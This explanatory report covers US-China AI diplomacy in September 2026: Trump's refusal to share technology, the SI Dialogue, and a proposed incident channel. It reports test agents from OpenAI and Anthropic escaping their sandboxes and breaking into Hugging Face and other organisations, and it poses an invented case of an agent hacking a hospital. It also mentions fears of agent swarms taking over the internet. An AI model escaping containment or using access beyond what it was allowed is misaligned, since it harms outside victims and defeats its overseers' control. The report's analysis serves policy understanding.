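# Trump's refusal to work with China on AI safety in autumn 2026

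## What led up to the September 2026 summit?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump said he did not want to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on governing artificial intelligence (AI). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported his view that doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better AI products than their Chinese competitors. Xi had visited Washington only the week before, for a summit that produced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Later on 29 September, Trump announced the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement with six technology companies. The Standard reported that the accord has no stated consequences for companies that do not comply.

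### The technology and the rivalry over it

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By May 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, wrote Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. This ability helps defenders repair flaws but also helps criminals exploit them, so Anthropic held Mythos back from public release.

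An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using software and the internet over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can book a trip or work through a mailbox, often with no human watching (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, on the fact-checking site PolitiFact).

Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips. The United States has an advantage in compute and protects it with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, defended the controls in The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) as a narrow measure, covering a very small fraction of trade, to stop China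 from using the technology against the United States or its allies. Trump has relaxed them somewhat. Shortly before he met Xi in May 2026, Washington cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200 AI chips each from the American company Nvidia, though The Next Web reported after the meeting that none had yet shipped. Beijing caused part of the delay. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the Chinese government as torn between a shortage of compute and a fear of depending on American chips.

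Chinese developers have other ways to keep up, such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This can copy part of the other model's ability cheaply. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and that Beijing replies that Washington wants a monopoly. Chinese companies have also put their effort into inexpensive open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. Most American frontier models are closed. This matters for safety because a company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one once people have downloaded it.

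"AI safety" is a loose term that covers misuse, accidents and loss of control. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from the company's own service, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. In accidents, nobody intends the harm. Tuquero gives a mild example from August 2026, when a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class and the agent booked several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from the waiting list. The gravest possibility is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not choose and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. These categories overlap, since an accident with a sufficiently capable agent begins to resemble a small loss of control.

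A model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere, as Singer put it. In the spring of 2026, the US and Chinese governments were considering talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups with open-source tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Daily Signal relayed.

### The summer of 2026

Until July, officials in Washington worried mostly about misuse. In June, Trump signed an executive order under which the government asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos models that month over fears that hackers would exploit them, and that OpenAI later delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's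 request.

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that an intruder had spent several days in its systems and stolen data, and that it had alerted the FBI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had carried out the attack, without orders from any hacker. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that the solution to their test would be there. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, including 70,000 in one week, and that around 700 took part in the attack.

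OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards on hacking for the test, so the episode is weak evidence about how its products behave in ordinary use. Experts whom Tuquero interviewed saw no sign that the agents had a will of their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared them to a chess program that beats him by pursuing its objectives. That explanation is not especially comforting, since the agents' objective was only to pass a test. OpenAI also took longer than Hugging Face to realise what had happened. A government review shortly before release would have done little about any of this, because the trouble arose while the company was still testing.

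OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three had not noticed. On 9 September the company disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. By then it had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Because two rival companies had reported incidents within weeks of each other, it was hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as one firm's carelessness.

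The day before that fourth disclosure, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives", and that some of the people building AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

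Coxon's testimony was an insider's forecast, and he disclosed no wrongdoing. His three years of research were split between the two companies, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had less to gain than most insiders because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said, in a remark that bears directly on Trump's later argument, that there was at times "excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry, which helped people justify pressing on.

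By then AI safety had become an issue in the congressional elections due on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Politicians and some industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown. Trump called fears that AI threatened humanity a "hoax", and a bipartisan Senate effort to write AI legislation stalled.

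### Earlier talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had been discussing AI, on and off, for more than two years. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that government experts should meet, and the first official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the US had raised misuse of AI, including by China. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the Chinese side stressed its objection to American "restrictions and repression" and its preference for the United Nations as the main forum.

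According to Singer, the result was poor because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Washington would not trade chips for safety commitments, so there was little left to negotiate. The list of delegates only partly supports this explanation, since China's team also included officials from its ministries of science and industry and from its internet regulator. But the two governments' own accounts support his claim that the two sides had different aims.

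Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. He also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to an AI, and had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. The agreement was a statement of principle with no way to verify that either side complied, and little further cooperation followed for a year and a half.

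Trump himself reopened the subject in May 2026, after two days of talks with Xi in Beijing. He told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, and when asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The leaders signed no framework but agreed to open a dialogue between the two governments, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific than Trump and spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

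Mythos seems to be much of the reason the two sides could agree in 2026 to a conversation that had failed in 2024. Lee writes that Chinese officials at first took Anthropic's warnings about the model for American hype, or for a pretext to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Singer also points to growing Chinese work on safety, such as the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the results similar to his own company's. The quarrel over chips remained, but both developments gave Beijing a reason to discuss safety for its own sake.

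Reuters first reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, the same day that OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington on 24 September. A week before the summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be close to impossible and that the leaders did not need one. She thought it would be enough for them to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

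## What exactly did Trump refuse?

Trump never formally refused to work with China. Over six days he wrote one social media post and spoke at three events, and news organisations summarised his statements as a decision not to work with China. Those statements rule out some kinds of cooperation much more clearly than others. They also describe only his position in late September. On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

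### His statements from 24 to 29 September

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would feature heavily in their talks, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although researchers use it to mean AI far beyond human ability. Trump added that China took the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. The claim about China is doubtful, because Xi said at the White House that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*.

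The post is hard to interpret because "it" could refer to the technology, the law or the state of talks with Beijing. The Los Angeles Times took Trump to mean that he would not negotiate limits on AI development. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the paper that he had "tepid expectations" for the summit because Trump did not want guardrails, but that a hotline was likely. In May Trump had spoken of possibly working with Xi on guardrails, but by September the guardrail he had in mind was an American government department.

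Trump also told reporters on the South Lawn of the White House on 26 September, after the summit had ended, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* has the fullest version of these remarks and takes them as a sign that the United States would limit what it shared with China. On the same day, the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a round of AI talks in November, so Trump can't have been refusing all contact on the subject.

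In the same exchange he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He was mainly replying to the American politicians and executives who wanted a slowdown. He likened their warnings to global warming and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, which he also considers hoaxes. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes him as saying, "What they wanna do is stop our progress."

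On the morning of 29 September, Trump spoke at the Mellon Auditorium in Washington, where his administration was launching America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that helps people use government services. The statement that he did not want to work with Xi on "governing" AI comes from a Reuters report carried by KSL. "Governing" was Reuters' word, and the sentence it quoted from Trump was narrower. He said that the United States was ahead of China and all others, and "I want to keep it that way." He also said that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". Three days earlier, Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) had used Trump's own verb in its headline.

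The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline quoted more of the speech in *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. Trump said that he did not want to "mix it up" with potential competitors. If he did, "we're going to be giving a lot of secrets", and the Chinese would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know". The reported rejection of a joint venture also comes from this article. "Joint venture" is the reporter's phrase and isn't in the quoted remarks, but it is a fair summary, since Trump was explaining why he would not pool US knowledge with China's.

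That afternoon, after lunch with technology executives, Trump took questions on the White House driveway with the executives standing behind him. The transcript, Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), covers almost 32 minutes. A reporter began by asking who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, and Trump replied that AI was now called SI. Asked whether the accord the companies had signed was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." Another reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, and Trump talked instead about its good uses in medicine. He mentioned Xi while praising American talent, saying the Chinese leader would admit that these were the smartest people in the world at what they do.

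Trump's most sweeping remark of the week also came on 29 September. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" and "Why would I want to do anything?"

Many readers learned of this a few days late. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), which put the refusal in the headline and the accord in the line below, appeared on 2 October, when the remarks were between three and eight days old. MyJoyOnline had already covered the refusal and the accord together on 29 September. Trump made the two decisions on the same day, but he spoke against working with China in the morning, before the lunch at which the executives discussed the accord with him. In the remarks that reporters quoted that day, he did not present the accord as a replacement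 for cooperation with Beijing. Journalists made that connection, although he may have thought of the accord that way himself.

### Four meanings of "working with China"

Working with China on AI could mean developing it jointly, in a shared laboratory or company. It could mean sharing technology that each country has built separately, such as chips, trained models or research methods. Each country could also slow its own development on condition that the other does the same. Or the two could agree on safety rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release or which accidents one government must report to the other. Governments can agree on a rule without exchanging technology, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

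| What Trump could have refused | His closest words | How far the words go |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI jointly | "I would rather not integrate" (26 September); "mix it up" (29 September) | A clear refusal |
| Sharing technology | "you don't open it up to each other" (26 September); "giving a lot of secrets" (29 September) | A clear refusal, with his reason attached |
| Slowing down together | "not going to be putting on brakes" (26 September) | A refusal to slow down at all, with no mention of China slowing down too |
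| Agreeing on safety rules | "leave it exactly where it is" (24 September); "I didn't want to do anything" (29 September) | Vague, and reporters supplied the references to limits and governing |

The evidence is strongest that Trump refused to share technology. By "integrate" he probably also meant sharing technology rather than joint development, because his next sentence was about opening up to the other side. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, reported after the summit that Trump did not want to share the country's technological lead, but that his government had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents.

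It is reasonable to infer that Trump rejected a joint slowdown, since a president who refuses to slow down at all would presumably also refuse to do so with China. But he was answering American critics and describing what would happen if the United States held itself back. None of the remarks above is about an offer from Beijing to slow down at the same time, and his argument about protecting the lead would need some adjusting to answer such an offer.

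Trump's words are least clear on safety rules, the subject of most of the headlines. He made his strongest statement against international rules on 22 September, before Xi arrived, in a speech to the UN General Assembly in New York. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump* (RedState, 2026), published on a partisan conservative site that welcomed the speech, quotes the passage at length. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in. In that speech Trump ruled out a world regulator, and probably any treaty that resembles one. An understanding between two governments about, say, reporting accidents would be much smaller, and it is not obvious that he meant to exclude it.

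Trump's remark "I didn't want to do anything" would rule out the incident channel if he meant it literally, but his own government's conduct makes that unlikely. The Los Angeles Times reported that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 21 September that the United States itself was proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other. Both governments announced the incident channel five days later. The Associated Press also softened the remark, introducing it by saying that Trump did not want to cooperate "too much". Either he was speaking loosely or he did not count a communication channel as doing anything. The quotations support the claim that he refused rules limiting what American companies may build, but not the claim that he rejected every agreement on safety.

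Trump most plainly refused joint development and shared technology, which few advocates of safety cooperation had asked for. Singer's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), for example, proposed that the two countries exchange good practice in testing, such as how to organise "red teams", groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness before release. But he also wanted "clear limits to what each side shares". He argued that neither side should explain how it tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or pass on specialist knowledge in fields like biology that could make a model more dangerous. He recommended that the US government work closely with developers so that the talks did not give away intellectual property or national security information.

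Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar distinction. Both restrict access to their products in China and have said that national security requires the United States to protect its lead, the Associated Press reported a week before the summit. Both were also calling for cooperation with China on safety. Experts who spoke to VOA after the summit did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation either. They thought a system for notifying each other of incidents was more realistic.

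Trump's worry about secrets still applies to some of these proposals. Explaining how to test a model reveals something about how models fail, which a government could find useful. This is a reason to be careful about which methods to discuss, as Singer was, but it is a weaker objection to a phone call about an AI agent that has broken into a hospital's computers.

### The reasons he gave

The reason Trump gave most often was the American lead in AI. He mentioned it at the UN, on the South Lawn and at the Mellon Auditorium, and on 26 September he estimated it as "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", with some people saying two. He also believed that only one country can win. He told the General Assembly that "whoever wins AI" wins, and said at the America.gov launch that nobody was in third place and that "it's all between us and China". If so, anything that helps China catch up is a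 loss for the United States, even if it also makes both countries somewhat safer.

Trump also argued that cooperation would harm American companies, KSL reported, and MyJoyOnline quoted him as saying the harm would come from the loss of secrets. He made a different economic argument against restrictions in general, which applies with or without China. At the launch, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press. House Speaker Mike Johnson had combined the two arguments in a television interview the day before, saying that a moratorium or heavy regulation would lose the race to China.

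Trump also thought the danger of AI was exaggerated, or a "hoax". On 26 September he mocked people who predict that "everybody's going to be dead". He was less dismissive at the UN, where he said AI was amazing, "but we have to be careful". So he seems to have accepted that AI needs some watching, while rejecting the catastrophic predictions that made others want an agreement with Beijing.

Trump thought the United States already had what it needed to monitor AI. He told the General Assembly that the Justice Department had acted "very powerfully" on "this very subject" before, though he named no case in the passage that RedState quotes. He said other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". After the lunch on 29 September, he also cited the FBI and the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

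## What had Trump and Xi agreed on AI?

Trump and Xi had agreed on two AI measures, which the White House had already published when Trump told reporters on 26 September that he would rather not "integrate" with China. The governments would hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, which Washington calls the SI Dialogue, and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Neither measure limits what companies in either country may build.

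### The two governments' versions

Each government published its own list of the summit's results. The White House released its list late on Friday 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Three sentences in it cover the dialogue and the channel, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes them. The Chinese foreign ministry followed on Saturday with eight points, which are in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh point covers AI.

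| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
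| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; "AI" throughout |

Apart from the name, the two versions are so similar that officials probably worked from a shared draft. China's commerce ministry later gave the deadline as the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, though "by November" alone could mean before the month began.

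According to the same ministry statement, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held the first session during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, which is why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange when they had only just announced the talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* therefore seems wrong to describe the November talks as inaugural. It was less clear who would take part in November. The Korea Times took the "next" exchange to mean the meeting that Trump and Xi expected to have at a regional summit in Shenzhen, while the commerce ministry's account suggests another session between Bessent and He.

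According to the ministry, the dialogue is part of the existing channel for trade negotiations, a detail missing from the White House's three sentences. This helps because Bessent and He already meet often and report to their leaders, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and rare earths. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two countries had extended it by only two months, Mint reported. If the trade negotiations broke down, the AI talks could easily stop too, for reasons unrelated to AI.

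### One technology, two names

The governments differed most over what to call the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had seemed to like the new name. Mint noted that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson would say only that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the phrase used by the US side". Two days later, another ministry spokesman still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". On this evidence, Xi tolerated the American name but did not adopt it.

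Trump told reporters on 26 September that he objected to the old name because "artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake", according to CBS News. He made the new name official on 29 September with an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the order, treats the order as an attempt to improve the image of an unpopular technology. The article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

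The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and forbids them to acknowledge the older terms where the order applies. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that SI covers the same technologies that American law already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

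Under the order, "SI incident" and "AI incident" mean the same thing, so the channel has the same scope in both versions of the agreement with China despite the different names. If the White House had adopted the much narrower meaning that researchers use, the American version might not have covered an ordinary agent that broke into a company's network. A future law with a narrower definition could still create that problem.

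### How the channel came about

In May, Trump and Xi had committed to a dialogue on AI and little else. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope or content, as the newsletter aisafetychina pointed out at the time. The idea for the incident channel seems to have come from the American side in the week of the summit.

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The talks lasted about nine hours, according to 余's report for a Hong Kong news agency, *中美人工智能對話啟動 美方倡設通報機制*. Afterwards Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Business Standard, dates these remarks to that Sunday evening, a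 day earlier than the Los Angeles Times did. Bessent argued that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any other activity that crosses borders.

Greer went further, saying that the United States and China, as the two most powerful countries on earth, had to be able to cooperate on AI as well as on trade. Six days later Trump said that he would rather not "integrate" with China, because the United States was leading. Greer was speaking about a channel and a dialogue, and Trump mainly about American technology, so they may not have disagreed much. But a Chinese official comparing their statements could reasonably have wondered which one described American policy.

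American export controls had done more than any other subject to spoil the 2024 talks. Greer said that this time the negotiators had not discussed them when they talked about AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. In May, Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that the two sides might get on better if they kept the sale of advanced chips for separate meetings.

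Trump appears to have approved the channel himself. On 21 September, Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, citing unnamed sources, that the president would make the decision himself. The White House announced the channel four days later. That makes it hard to argue that his officials agreed to something he opposed.

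Bessent had asked for a notification mechanism, under which each government would tell the other when something went wrong. The two governments instead announced a "communication channel", which lets them do so without plainly obliging them to. They also dropped the condition that an incident must affect national security. The channel therefore covers more kinds of incident than the American proposal but may require less when one happens. The weaker wording could be a matter of drafting, with the duties to follow later. Berkowitz (2026) observed on 26 September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give.

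### How an incident channel works

Berkowitz noted that some people had compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was in fact a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link. They chose text over speech so that each side could write in its own language and consult translators and advisers before answering.

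The hotline was useful for explaining actions that the other side could see but might misread. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, because Soviet forces in the area might have detected them without knowing their purpose.

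Governments choose what to send over a hotline, but a notification agreement requires them to report certain events. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon it was also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, staffed day and night. A year later they promised to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including where it would take off and land. By then they had settled which events to report, how soon to report them, what to include and which office would receive the report.

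Chinese scholars have drawn the same parallel. In China Daily, an expert named Teng pointed out that Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks together while competing fiercely, and argued that crisis communication on AI could work the same way. The comparison is limited because nuclear missiles belong to governments and their launches can be detected by satellites and radar, while an AI agent usually belongs to a company and can spend days in somebody's network before anyone notices.

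The United States' record with China is also less encouraging than its record with the Soviet Union. In September 2015 President Obama and Xi agreed that each country would respond to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for difficult cases. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. In NOWnews' *川習會登場前傳好消息！中美官方證實：首度針對AI展開對話*, the China director of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, asked how an AI hotline would work and said that earlier crisis hotlines between the two countries had not always worked. Aalok Mehta, who had predicted a hotline before the summit, told the Los Angeles Times that its value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

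### An invented case: the hospital in Chengdu

Suppose an American company is testing how well its AI agent can hack, and someone has left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The agent breaks into the servers of a hospital in Chengdu, copies patient records and locks doctors out of the system that stores medical scans. Nobody told it to attack a hospital. The hospital's technicians can see only that an intruder is using American internet addresses.

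Chinese investigators would have good reason to suspect American intelligence. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, has warned that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. With a working channel, an American official could explain that a company's test had gone wrong and the company had stopped the agent. The hospital could then concentrate on recovering its scans.

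But the official would first have to learn of the intrusion. In the summer's real cases, Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, and two of the first three victims in Anthropic's cases noticed nothing. If the hospital raised the alarm, Beijing would call Washington, and whoever answered might have to phone one AI company after another to find out whose agent it was. If the company noticed first, it would have to tell the American government before the government could tell anyone else. The passages that the two governments published about the channel do not mention companies.

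Neither government named the office that would make or receive a call. Bessent and He lead the talks, but a finance minister is not an obvious contact for a problem with a hospital's servers. The call could instead go between the two countries' cyber security agencies, which would understand the problem, or between the leaders' own advisers, who could stop a retaliation. According to the Chinese list, the two governments also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, so they might have two channels for an incident that looked like a military attack, with no rule for which to use.

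Under the American proposal of 20 September, the break-in would have counted only if it could affect national security. A break-in at one hospital probably would not meet that standard, but break-ins at fifty on the same night probably would. The final wording has no threshold, so each government can apply its own. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what is off limits. Tsinghua CISS has proposed that they identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, and Teng wanted them to share information on threats to hospitals and power grids. If hospitals were a protected category, the duty officer in Washington would not need to judge how serious the break-in was.

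At a minimum, the Americans would need to tell the hospital when the agent entered, which files it changed and whether it is still running. Beijing would also want the agent's activity logs, to check the American account and look for other victims. Trump's concern about secrets has some force here. If the agent found an unknown software flaw, explaining it fully would give Chinese intelligence a new way into every system with that flaw, including American ones. Saying nothing would leave the hospital exposed. The Americans could explain only how to repair the flaw, but a skilled reader can often work out the attack from the repair. No published rule settles how much they would have to reveal.

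Even a few hours' delay in giving notice matters to the doctors. The 1971 agreement required notice "immediately", but how strict that is depends on whether the time is counted from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic took until late July to find incidents that went back to April. If one of the victims had been a Chinese hospital, a deadline counted from the incident would have been impossible to meet, while one counted from discovery would have allowed notice to arrive three months late. The two governments could ask for a short warning as soon as anyone suspects an incident, with a fuller report to follow, but so far they have not published any deadline.

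Speed also affects whether Beijing would believe the call. Blaming a runaway agent is a convenient excuse for a government whose hackers have been caught, so the explanation would sound like an alibi if it came after China had made an accusation. A notice that arrives before the hospital has found the intruder is fairly persuasive, because a spy agency has little reason to expose its own undetected operation. A channel would therefore be much less useful if both governments used it only after being accused than if they used it early.

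### Does the agreement contradict the refusal?

Trump's refusal doesn't contradict what he and Xi had agreed, on the most natural reading of both. He refused to share American technology or slow its development, and neither is needed to discuss risks or to give a warning about a hospital. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump told Xi at their summit on 24 September that the two countries should continue their dialogue, including on AI, as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported.

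The same account may explain Trump's odd use of the word "integrate". Xi had told him that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. If Trump had that in mind two days later, he was turning down a Chinese suggestion that went well beyond the agreement. This is a guess, but it fits what he said next, that he was "not looking to open it up".

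The refusal could still narrow the SI Dialogue. American officials preparing to meet China have to take account of the president's public statements, so limits on development were ruled out from the start. Bessent has suggested two other topics, according to Yeni Şafak. One is the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments want to keep such capabilities away from terrorists and criminals, and they can discuss this without revealing much about their own models.

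Bessent's other topic, autonomous agents that nobody can control, is harder to discuss in general terms. The best-known cases so far come from American companies, and a useful conversation about preventing more would have to cover how those agents escaped and why the safeguards failed. If American officials treat those details as secret, the two governments can still agree on whom to call after an escape, but they will find it much harder to help each other prevent one.

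## Who wanted cooperation with China, and who did not?

Much of the pressure on Trump to work with China on AI safety came from the American companies whose lead he said he was protecting. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted more from the two governments than a dialogue and a hotline. They also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so they agreed with Trump more than their public quarrel suggested.

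### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, twelve days before Trump received Xi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timeline is a guess, but Amodei can see his company's unreleased work.

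Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". He did not insist on that order.

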